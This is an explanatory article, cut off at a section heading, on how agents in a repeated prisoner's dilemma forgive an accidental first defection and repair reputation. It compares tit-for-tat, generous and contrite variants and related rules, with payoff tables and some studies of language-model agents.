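# Forgiveness and reputation repair for AI agents after a first defection

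## What a first defection is and why it is ambiguous

In game theory and the study of interacting software agents, to defect is to choose the action that benefits oneself at a partner's expense. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after a partner defects, and reputation repair is the conduct by which an agent with a bad record regains others' cooperation. Both matter wherever agents deal with each other more than once, whether they are simple trading programs or language-model agents that carry out tasks for users. A first defection is the first time in such a relationship that one partner sees the other defect, whether intentionally or by mistake. The injured agent must then retaliate, forgive or wait for more evidence, usually without knowing why the failure happened.

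### The game and its payoffs

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs runs through this literature, from Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, to recent work on AI agents:

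| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. The usual definition also requires that 2R exceed T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

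When the game repeats, a partner can answer a defection in the next round. This changes the calculation only if the players do not know which round is the last. With a known end, nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore assume a constant probability w, the continuation probability, that another round will follow, so the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), an experiment with human players, set w at 7/8, for a mean of eight rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of language-model agents, set the chance of another round at 99% in its prompt, for a mean of 100 rounds. Two players who always cooperate in that game can expect 300 points each.

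### Four causes of one observation

Suppose one agent sends another a file of price data every morning and gets a forecast in return. One morning the second agent's log shows no usable file. At least four things may have happened.

The supplier may have had the file ready but given its computing time to a better-paying customer. In that case, the missed delivery is an intentional defection, the kind that the basic prisoner's dilemma describes.

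A first defection may be an execution error, in which the agent meant to cooperate but its action came out as defection. For example, a supplier may send a file that the network drops, and both sides can see afterwards that nothing arrived. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, use nearly the same example, an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network is down. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) points out that a shortage of resources can also prevent intended cooperation.

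A third possibility is that the file arrived on time but the receiving agent's software logged it as missing, which is a perception error. The supplier did what it meant to do, so if the receiver retaliates, the supplier sees the retaliation as an unprovoked first defection.

Finally, the file may have arrived with wrong figures because the supplier misread its source. This is a failure of competence. The supplier gained nothing by it, so strictly it is not a defection, though it still harms the receiver. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this case with language models, using a teammate whose answers were sometimes wrong. People treat failures of competence as a separate category. *Promises and Lies* (2014) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology earned more trust than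 a denial when the charge was incompetence, but less when the charge was a lack of integrity.

The right response depends on what caused the apparent defection. Retaliation can deter an agent that chose to defect. After a dropped message, it only adds a second loss, and after a perception error, it makes the supposed victim the first agent to actually defect. If the supplier is incompetent, neither punishment nor forgiveness helps much, because it will keep making mistakes either way. It is more useful to check the supplier's work or find another supplier.

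Boerlijst and colleagues show that a rule that recovers well from errors of execution can break down under errors of perception. The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate, however. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) describe a tournament between programs in which one move in ten was reversed and the player who had chosen that move was not told. If the first player chose to cooperate, its move was reversed and the second player defected, the first recorded that it had cooperated with a defector, while the second recorded that both had defected. The official record was correct, but the two players disagreed about what had happened, much as they would after a perception error.

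Even two agents that never intend to defect should expect a first defection in a long relationship. If each has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake on any move, the chance of at least one mistaken defection in a hundred rounds is about 87%.

Rand and colleagues provide the best evidence that the damage comes more from the ambiguity than from the errors. In their experiment, pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs different from the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here, and the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Some pairs saw only what the other player had done, while others also saw what the other player had meant to do. A further group played without errors. Players who could see intentions cooperated more than those who could not, and about as much as players in the game without errors. More than two thirds of the players who could see intentions used strategies that ignored the accidental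 outcomes, even though the accidents still lost them points.

A software agent may be unable to consider that its partner meant to cooperate and defected by mistake. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, point out that learning agents in this game commonly represent the situation by the moves actually played. An agent built that way cannot represent what its partner intended, so it treats every defection as deliberate and retaliates too much.

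### One mistake between two tit-for-tat agents

A compact notation for strategies makes the harm from over-retaliation easier to see. In a memory-one strategy, the agent's probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. The strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities, (p_R, p_S, p_T, p_P), one for each payoff the agent may have just received. For example, p_S is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and p_T is the probability that it cooperates after it defected and its partner cooperated.

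Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. The partner cooperated in outcomes R and T and defected in S and P, so TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). Grim trigger (GRIM) cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. It can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0) because it cooperates only if both players just cooperated. Under both rules, the probability of cooperating right after a partner's defection is zero. This probability is the rule's generosity, q, and raising it above zero is the simplest way to make a rule more forgiving.

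Now let two TFT agents meet, and let agent A defect by mistake in round 1. No further errors occur.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays** | defect (error) | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| **B plays** | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **A receives** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **B receives** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In round 2 agent B copies the mistaken defection, while A copies B's cooperation from round 1. In round 3 A copies B's defection, while B copies A's cooperation. This alternation never ends, and each agent averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, even though neither intended the conflict and both are following their rule correctly. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes it as the basic weakness of tit-for-tat in a noisy world. With a 99% chance of another round, A can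 expect about 251 points and B about 249 instead of 300 each, so one mistake loses the pair a sixth of their possible total.

A second error does not reliably restore cooperation. It does if it turns a retaliation into a cooperative move, but if it turns a cooperative move into a defection, both agents defect and earn 1 point a round until another error occurs. Over a very long game with occasional errors of both kinds, two TFT agents spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round. Rarer errors make each phase last longer but don't change these long-run figures.

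GRIM does far worse. After the same mistake in round 1, both agents defect in every later round, and the expected totals drop to 104 and 99. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds the same difference between TFT and GRIM when players take turns. A pair of TFT players needs another mistake to return to cooperation, while a pair of GRIM players cannot return to it at all.

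GRIM's severity lets it deter deliberate defection in shorter relationships than TFT can. An agent that defects on purpose against GRIM gains 5 once and then 1 a round, which is worse than a steady 3 whenever w is above 1/2. Against TFT, it could defect once, accept one round of retaliation and resume cooperating, which is better than steady cooperation unless w is above 2/3. But GRIM's severity also means losing nearly everything after an accidental defection.

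Every rule for responding to a defection has to balance the risk of forgiving too little against the risk of forgiving too much. An agent that forgives too little will eventually destroy a good relationship over a dropped message. An agent that forgives everything can be exploited. If its partner defects in every round, the partner gets 5 points each time and the forgiving agent gets 0, when it could have had 1 by defecting too.

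After a first defection, though, failing to forgive an accident can lose an agent more points than forgiving a partner that will go on defecting. An agent that forgives such a partner once loses 1 point in the next round, because it scores 0 instead of 1. When two TFT agents fail to forgive an accident, each loses half a point in every remaining round. Au and Nau similarly argue that temporary tolerance is worth losing a few points, because in their experience cooperation is hard to re-establish once both sides are defecting. Their argument covers a short delay before retaliating, and it gets weaker with each further defection that the agent lets pass.

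### Why an early defection is harder to read

How long an agent should tolerate a partner depends on how likely it is that the defection was an accident, and in the opening rounds the agent has very little evidence about that. Suppose again that one move in ten misfires. Before a round begins, the agent assigns probability p to its partner intending to cooperate. If it sees a defection, an accident has weight 0.1 × p and a deliberate defection has weight 0.9 × (1 − p). An accident is the likelier explanation only if p is above 0.9. Mahadew and Shock give the general condition, which is that p must be greater than one minus the error rate.

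With an old partner, the agent can estimate p from experience. A standard estimate after n rounds of unbroken cooperation is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which passes 0.9 after nine rounds. With a new partner, the agent has to assume a value for p. If it assumes 0.5, the chance that a first-round defection was an accident is 10%. If it assumes 0.95, the chance is 68%. The same defection can therefore support opposite conclusions, and the two agents have no earlier rounds to show which assumption was right.

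Au and Nau illustrate the value of a record of past behavior with a story from the First World War. During an informal truce, a German salvo landed near British troops, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to call out that the Prussian artillery was to blame. The British believed him because his explanation fitted his unit's earlier conduct. They would have had much less reason to believe the same explanation from a newly arrived unit.

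A defection could do more harm at the start of a relationship, or it could do more harm later, when there is more trust to destroy and betrayal comes as more of a shock. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) tested both predictions. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner that either never defected or defected twice in a row, in the first two rounds, after five cooperative rounds, or after ten. The partner then cooperated for thirty rounds whatever the participant did. In the last ten rounds, participants cooperated 69% of the time if their partner had defected at the start, 92% if it had defected after ten cooperative rounds, and 88% if it had never defected. In a second experiment, the figures were 61%, 86% and 83%. The participants had read a text on the benefits of cooperation beforehand, so they probably expected a friendly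 partner, and the effect might be smaller among people who expect little cooperation.

Chen found something similar in language models. In her game, agents could pay to check a teammate's work, and she measured trust by how much checking dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no memory of earlier games and 1.3 when it remembered a teammate that had always been right. If the teammate had failed once, in the first game, Claude made 2.1 checks per game over the later, error-free games. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2.6 checks without memory to 0.6 with the reliable teammate, but made 2.8 after a first-game failure, so ten error-free games did not lead it to trust that teammate more than a stranger.

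The models differed in whether early or late failures led to more checking. When the teammate failed twice, Opus aimed fewer of its later checks at that teammate if the failures followed three reliable games than if they came at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more, as if they gave more weight to failures that followed a good record. The later failures were also more recent when Chen measured this, which may explain part of the difference.

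## How much the injured agent should forgive

After a first defection, the injured agent must choose its generosity, q, which is the probability that it cooperates after the other agent defects. Tit for tat (TFT) always answers defection with defection, so its q is zero. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that occasional disturbances drastically worsen TFT's performance, however rare they are. Some unconditional generosity repairs the damage, and Molander concluded that an agent can add it without risking exploitation. How much it can add depends on the payoffs.

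### Why tit-for-tat fails at any error rate

C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and ε for the probability that an agent's move misfires, independently of the other's. The table shows what two TFT agents, A and B, play after each possible outcome, with A's move listed first.

| Last round | Neither errs | Only A errs | Only B errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | CC | DC | CD | DD |
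| **CD** | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| **DC** | CD | DD | CC | DC |
| **DD** | DD | CD | DC | CC |

Each column contains every outcome exactly once, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, whatever the value of ε. Errors also let play pass from any outcome to any other, so the probabilities approach this even split from any starting point. The long-run average is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

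The error rate only determines how fast this happens. *Direct Reciprocity*, a chapter of Sigmund's book *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010), gives the equation for how a player's chance of cooperating changes from round to round. For two TFT agents, the gap between that chance and one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε each round, where ε is the error rate. With a 1% error rate, each agent has a 99% chance of cooperating in the first round, about 75% in the 34th and 57% in the 100th.

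Even 2.25 may be optimistic, because it depends on agents sometimes cooperating by accident. Sigmund thinks such accidents are unlikely in many settings. A player may fail to donate because it is out of funds, but it seldom gives away money it meant to keep. Similarly, a data supplier's file may get lost, but a supplier is unlikely to send a file it meant to withhold. If only intended cooperation can fail, two TFT agents eventually reach a round in which both defect. Since no later error can get them out, their long-run average payoff is 1.

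### The largest generosity that does not invite defection

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after a partner's cooperation and cooperates with probability q after a defection. The upper limit on q depends on what a self-interested partner could gain by exploiting this forgiveness. We assume for now that the game is very long and free of errors.

Suppose the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It scores 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2 points. In the next round, the GTFT agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, leaving the partner with 0 instead of 3, so the partner's expected loss is 3(1 − q). After that, the GTFT agent sees cooperation and cooperates again. The defection brings no net gain if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.

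The partner could instead defect in every round. It then gets 5 whenever the GTFT agent forgives and 1 whenever it doesn't, for an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This average doesn't exceed 3 as long as q is at most 1/2.

The lower of the two limits applies, so the largest safe generosity with these payoffs is 1/3. In general it is

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) proved in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that a partner would gain nothing from a more elaborate strategy. Against a rule that looks only at the partner's last move, some best reply depends only on the partner's own last move and involves no randomness, so the partner need only consider always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two. Alternating repeats the single defection above, so it gives the same limit of 1/3. Glynatsi and colleagues credit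 GTFT to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

Much of the literature uses a simpler prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a benefit b. Both limits then reduce to 1 − c/b. The donation game is additive, meaning each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on its partner's. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, explain that in such games some best reply to a one-step rule always repeats a single action, so there is no need to check alternation. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not additive, since T + S is 5 and R + P is 4. Defecting gains an agent 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so alternation sets the tighter limit.

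Suppose two GTFT agents with q = 1/3 meet, and A defects by mistake in round 1. In round 2, A cooperates and B forgives with probability 1/3, which restores cooperation. Otherwise B retaliates, and A faces the same choice in round 3. Each retaliation is followed by another 1/3 chance of forgiveness, so the average number of retaliatory rounds is (1 − q)/q = 2. Including the original mistake, the pair loses 3 points on average, while two TFT agents with a 99% chance of another round lose 100. GTFT recovers from a perception error in the same way, because its response doesn't depend on who was at fault.

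When errors continue, GTFT agents' average payoffs can be calculated from the cooperation level that Sigmund derives. The second and third columns below show the average payoff to each of two GTFT agents playing each other when they mistakenly cooperate or defect on 1% or 5% of their moves. The last two columns show what a partner could earn against GTFT by alternating between cooperation and defection or by always defecting, if there were no errors.

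| q | Two GTFT agents, 1% errors | Two GTFT agents, 5% errors | Alternating partner | Always-defecting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (TFT)** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| **0.1** | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| **1/3** | 2.97 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| **1/2** | 2.98 | 2.90 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| **1** | 2.99 | 2.95 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

If 1% of moves are errors, forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly nine tenths of the points that tit for tat (TFT) loses to those errors. Raising the forgiveness rate from 1/3 to 1/2 adds only about 0.01 points per round, and it lets the other agent profit by alternating between cooperation and defection.

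Molander's assurance about exploitation is that GTFT gives a self-interested partner no reason to exploit it. This doesn't protect the agent from a partner that is malicious or badly programmed. At q = 1/3, a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 3 points a round, the same as it would by always cooperating, but the forgiving agent's average falls to about 2.17. A partner that defects in every round earns less than it would by cooperating, but it holds the agent to 0.67, when the agent could have earned 1 by defecting too. Setting q slightly below 1/3 at least makes alternating worse for the partner than cooperating.

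A rule can fail to spread even if it is safe to use. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, a large population started with randomly chosen rules, and players imitated those who earned more. At first, as Sigmund recounts, the rules closest to unconditional defection swept through the population. Rules close to TFT then often displaced them, and only then could more tolerant rules gain ground, until one close to GTFT took over. Sigmund told Discover magazine that he didn't want to give the impression that this happy ending was usual.

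### Forgiveness after a fixed time

An agent can also forgive after a set number of rounds. Under this kind of agreement, both agents defect for that many rounds after any defection, then return to cooperation. Neither has a reason to cooperate early, because cooperating while the other defects would earn it 0 instead of 1.

Under a two-round punishment, a deliberate defection gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each of the next two rounds, if the game gets that far. With continuation probability w, which acts as a discount factor, the defection has no expected net gain if 2w + 2w² is at least 2, which means w must be at least 0.618. One round of punishment is never enough, because the offender gains 2 points for certain and loses 2 with a probability below 1. Three rounds lower the threshold to 0.54, close to the 0.5 for GRIM, which punishes forever. Most of the deterrent effect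 of an endless punishment therefore comes from its first few rounds.

A fixed punishment lowers payoffs more when accidents trigger it more often. If each agent makes the wrong move by accident 5% of the time, the chance of at least one accident in a given round is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Cooperation lasts about 10.3 rounds on average, including the round with the accident, and two rounds of punishment follow. Punishment therefore takes up 2 rounds in every 12.3, or about 16% of play. Each agent averages roughly 2.65 points a round, compared with 2.25 for TFT and 2.86 for two GTFT agents with q = 1/3. With a 1% error rate, punishment takes up about 4% of play.

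In return, the two-round punishment deters defection in shorter relationships than TFT does. TFT's threshold is 2/3, and any generosity raises it. But both agents must agree on when the punishment started. Suppose A wrongly records a defection in round 1 and punishes in rounds 2 and 3. B sees an unprovoked defection in round 2 and punishes in rounds 3 and 4. A cooperates again in round 4 while B is still defecting, and A starts a new punishment unless it recognizes that B's defection is part of the same dispute.

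### Tit-for-two-tats and longer memories

Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) retaliates only when the partner has defected twice in a row. This makes it more tolerant than TFT, according to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. An isolated mistake between two TF2T agents lowers their combined score by 1 point and has no further effect.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes TF2T as much more forgiving than TFT under noise while still resistant to exploitation. TF2T does resist a partner that defects continuously, which gets 5 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 point per round after that. But a partner that defects every second round can exploit it, because TF2T retaliates only after two defections in a row. This partner alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4 per round, while the TF2T agent averages 1.5.

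TF2T fails the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derive for rules with two rounds of memory. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities of cooperating after "cooperate, defect" and after "defect, cooperate" may add up to at most 4/3, but under TF2T they add up to 2. In the donation game, TF2T fails the conditions whenever cooperation costs anything.

This weakness matters only if partners look for it. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports that in experiments with people, successful strategies in noisy games tended to let the first defection pass. But a learning program could find the alternating pattern by trial and error, and a fixed threshold makes this easier because it doesn't change while the program learns.

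An agent with two rounds of memory can close the gap by forgiving at random. The same conditions allow it to cooperate with probability 2/3 if the partner defected in one of the last two rounds, and 4/9 if it defected in both. Both probabilities are higher than GTFT's 1/3, but a single defection stays in memory for two rounds, with a one-third chance of retaliation in each. The expected penalty is therefore still 3 × 2/3 = 2 points, which exactly cancels the gain from defecting.

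Glynatsi and colleagues find the same pattern for longer memories in the donation game. If an agent counts its partner's defections over the last n rounds, it must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. Each defection stays in the count for n rounds, so the total reduction is at least c/b however long the memory is. A longer memory lets an agent spread the same minimum penalty over more rounds, with a smaller risk of retaliation in each.

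Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations in which agents imitate successful neighbors. Longer memory raised cooperation when rules could respond to the order of a partner's moves, but made almost no difference when rules could only count them.

Some rules with longer memories work only when both agents use nearly the same one. Under the all-or-none rules examined in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025), two agents cooperate only if their memories are the same length. Under the paper's own rule, coordinated reciprocity, agents with different thresholds can also cooperate, but agents cooperate most when their thresholds match. Mismatched settings are a practical concern for software agents from different developers, who have no particular reason to choose the same ones.

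### Errors and forgiveness in changing populations

Molander's result has a counterpart in whole populations. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, calculated how much repeated play helps cooperation spread, compared with single encounters. When agents chose among the four one-step rules that respond only to the partner's last move and never randomize, including TFT, repetition helped a great deal in the absence of errors, but the benefit disappeared at any error rate above zero. Among randomized one-step rules, such as GTFT, the benefit shrank steadily as errors became more common.

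Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory helps most in long relationships. In short or noisy relationships, rules that consider only the partner's moves did better than rules that consider both sides' moves. More surprisingly, rules without randomness generally supported cooperation better than randomized ones. This is little evidence against GTFT with a carefully chosen q, because the comparison is between whole families of rules, and most randomized rules are nothing like GTFT.

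More worrying for a forgiving agent, generosity can gradually increase. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations whose members copied players with higher payoffs and occasionally tried new rules. With two rounds of memory and a thousand players, the populations reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games he tested. In games where steady cooperation gives the highest payoff, they settled on rules that correct mistakes. When cooperation did collapse, it was usually because reciprocating players had drifted into being too lenient. While everyone cooperates, a strict agent gets no higher payoff than a lenient one, so copying players with higher payoffs doesn't keep q low. A varied population slowed the drift. Sigmund similarly observes that a cooperative population can lose its immunity to defectors if they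 try to invade too rarely.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, replaced imitation with learning. Each of 2,500 simulated agents repeatedly adjusted its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection in whatever direction most improved its own payoff against the rest. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by half as much as it raised its partner's, so the GTFT limit was close to 1/2. In every simulated population, forgiveness first fell almost to zero. If all the agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds differed widely enough, the slower learners were still returning cooperation when forgiveness reached its lowest point, which made cooperation profitable again, and the population moved to GTFT.

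Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population of equally fast learners playing generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) never returns to it after a slight increase in forgiveness. When most partners forgive more often than GTFT allows, an agent does better by returning cooperation less reliably, since its partners will probably overlook the defections. In 500 simulated disturbances of each kind of population, those with varied learning speeds always recovered, while those with uniform speeds never did. Small random errors in learning could also lead a large population to something like GTFT, but two noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. A designer who wants a pair of agents to be generous therefore probably can't rely on them to learn it from each other.

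### What the limit of one third assumes

The derivation of q = 1/3 assumes that the injured agent knows its partner's payoffs, and the result is sensitive to them. If the temptation to defect is 5.5 instead of 5, the limit falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If it is 4.5, the limit rises to 1/2. A client rarely knows how much its data supplier would earn by serving someone else, so a low q is safer. With 1% errors, two agents that use q = 1/6 still average 2.94 points a round, only 0.03 less than at q = 1/3.

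The one-third limit also assumes a very long game. In a shorter one, the partner may never face the retaliation, and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3w), where w is the chance of another round. At 99% the limit is 0.327, and at 7/8, the value in Rand and colleagues' experiment, it is 0.24. In a relationship that lasts three rounds on average, the limit is zero, so the agent should not forgive unconditionally at all.

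The basic formula contains no error rate, but errors leave less room for forgiveness because the agent can't reward cooperation every time. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, where no agent can cooperate with a probability above 1 − ε, the limit drops from 1 − c/b to 1 − c/b − ε. The error rate also determines how much generosity is worth using. An agent with q = 0.1 scores only slightly less than one with q = 1/3 when the error rate is 1%, but about a fifth of a point less per round when it is 5%. An agent that has just met its partner may have no good estimate of the error rate, and if it guesses too low, it will be stricter than it should be.

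Finally, the calculation treats each relationship as separate. An agent with many partners may let a dispute with one affect how it treats another, which *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) calls crosstalk. The more crosstalk there is, and the more partners each agent has, the less generous a group can be while still resisting a single agent that always defects. Without crosstalk, the group has its largest advantage over such a defector when q is zero. This value of q rises when there is some crosstalk, because some retaliation then hits agents that did nothing wrong, and falls again when crosstalk is heavy.

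## Contrition and other rules that restore cooperation after one error

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) forgives at random because it keeps no record of who started a dispute. Other rules end a dispute in a fixed number of rounds, either by tracking who was at fault or by following a pattern that leads both agents back to cooperation. These rules differ widely in how much each agent loses from a mistake.

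### Contrite tit-for-tat

In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden described a version of tit-for-tat (TFT) that researchers now call contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT). *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), quotes his definition at length. Each agent has either good or bad standing, and both start with good standing. An agent that cooperates always ends the round in good standing. An agent that defects ends it in bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning that the agent was in good standing before the round and its partner was not. CTFT defects only when a defection would be justified.

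Suppose two CTFT agents meet and A defects by mistake in round 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays** | defect (error) | cooperate | cooperate |
| **B plays** | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **A's standing afterwards** | bad | good | good |
| **B's standing afterwards** | good | good | good |
| **A receives** | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **B receives** | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In round 2, A cooperates because it is at fault, and B retaliates without losing its good standing. A therefore has no grounds to retaliate under CTFT, and cooperation resumes in round 3, whereas under TFT A would defect in that round and the retaliation would continue.

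Contrition also solves a theoretical problem with TFT. If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators tie with TFT agents and can spread among them. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that mistakes can break such ties. When agents can make a mistake on any move, every possible sequence of moves happens occasionally. A rule can then be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread against it, if it is the best reply to itself after every such sequence. Boyd found that a contrite version of TFT meets this condition. Unconditional defection does too, so stability alone doesn't explain how cooperation starts.

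Contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) deters deliberate defection about as well as tit-for-tat (TFT), with the same threshold of 2/3 for the continuation probability w. In a long enough game, it deters defection for any payoffs that meet the usual condition 2R > T + S. A CTFT agent therefore doesn't need to know its partner's exact payoffs, which a generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) agent needs in order to choose q.

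Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with unconditional defectors and received a steady supply of random new rules, including rules that used standing. CTFT or close variants of it took over in 79 of 100 runs with a temptation payoff of 5.5, and in 71 of 100 with a payoff of 3.5. The agents made execution errors but always saw each other's moves correctly, which suits CTFT best.

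### Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov, needs no labels. An agent repeats its last action if it received 5 or 3 points and switches if it received 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates only when both agents made the same move in the previous round. If A defects by mistake in round 1, A receives 5 and defects again in round 2, while B receives 0 and switches to defection. Both then receive 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 3.

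Forgiver, a rule from *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, defects once after its partner defects, then cooperates again even if the partner has kept defecting. The table shows how the three rules respond to each outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | CTFT | WSLS | Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| **Only the partner defected** | defect, unless the partner's defection was justified | defect | defect |
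| **Only the agent defected** | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| **Both defected** | cooperate, unless only the agent's defection was justified | cooperate | cooperate |

Forgiver has the same column as an older rule, Firm But Fair, which Neill (2001) compares with WSLS in *Optimality Under Noise*. Neither rule works in every kind of game. When both agents move at once, as in the examples so far, one mistake between two Firm But Fair agents leads to the same alternating defections as under TFT. Firm But Fair improves on TFT only in that the next error of either kind ends the alternation, so if errors are rare, the agents average 2.75 points a round in the long run instead of 2.25.

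When agents take turns, the results reverse. Many exchanges between software agents work this way, including the earlier example of a supplier that sends a price file and then receives a forecast. After one mistake, two WSLS agents repeat a six-move cycle of defection and cooperation, while two Firm But Fair agents recover after a single retaliation. CTFT recovers in both kinds of game. All the simulations of the alternating game by Boerlijst and colleagues ended with CTFT or mixtures of similar rules.

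Recovery also depends on whether an agent notices its own mistakes. Agents in the Forgiver model don't, so if A defects by accident and B retaliates, A takes this for an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn before both cooperate again. If A knew it had defected, it would accept B's retaliation, which would spare the pair one defection. A supplier can recognize its own failures this way if it checks its delivery log instead of assuming its files always arrive.

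The Forgiver study compared 26 simple rules over 100 rounds, with a 5% error rate and a benefit of cooperation three times its cost. Two Forgiver agents scored about 175 points each, against 107 for two WSLS agents and 105 for two TFT agents. Unconditional cooperators scored 190. Starting from 10,000 random mixtures of the rules, 77% of simulated populations settled on a mixture that was 83% Forgiver. When the benefit was twice the cost, a third of the populations did. The 26 rules included neither CTFT nor GTFT, so the study can't show whether Forgiver would do better than they do.

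### Who pays for a mistake

In the next table, both agents follow the same rule and move simultaneously. One agent defects by mistake in round 1, and no further errors occur. The last three columns compare the points received with what steady cooperation would earn, which is 3 points a round.

| Rule | Round in which cooperation resumes | Agent at fault | Injured agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
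| **Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T)** | 2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| **CTFT** | 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| **GTFT with q = 1/3, on average** | 4 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| **WSLS** | 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **TFT** | never | grows without limit | grows without limit | −1 per round |

If both agents make mistakes equally often, their shares even out over time and only the pair's total matters. With 1% errors, two CTFT agents average about 2.98 points a round and two WSLS agents about 2.95. Two TF2T agents average even more, but a partner can exploit TF2T by defecting every second round.

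How a rule divides the loss from an error matters more when one agent is less reliable than the other. Suppose A defects by mistake in 1% of rounds and B never does. Under WSLS, B loses 0.05 points a round and A loses nothing, so A has no reason to prevent errors. Under TF2T, A gains points from its mistakes. CTFT is the only rule in the table that restores cooperation and leaves the agent at fault worse off, which gives that agent a reason to be careful.

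CTFT doesn't fully compensate the injured agent. B loses 3 points in round 1 and gains only 2 by defecting against a cooperator in round 2. Sugden recognized this and described stricter versions in which the agent at fault must cooperate through two or more rounds of retaliation. With two rounds, B ends up 1 point ahead of where mutual cooperation would have left it, and A ends up 4 points behind. No whole number of rounds makes B exactly even with these payoffs.

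Sugden regarded the number of rounds as a convention, in which each side offers or demands what it expects the other to accept. With too few rounds, agents gain by defecting deliberately, and with too many, the agent at fault does better to give up its good standing and defect permanently. With the standard payoffs, an agent that owes r rounds should accept them only if 3wʳ is at least 1. One round of reparation deters deliberate defection when w is at least 0.67. Two rounds deter it in shorter relationships, but the agent at fault will accept them only when w is at least 0.58, or 0.69 for three rounds. Two rounds therefore work in the shortest relationships, though each mistake then loses the pair 3 points instead of 2.

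### When the agents disagree about who defected

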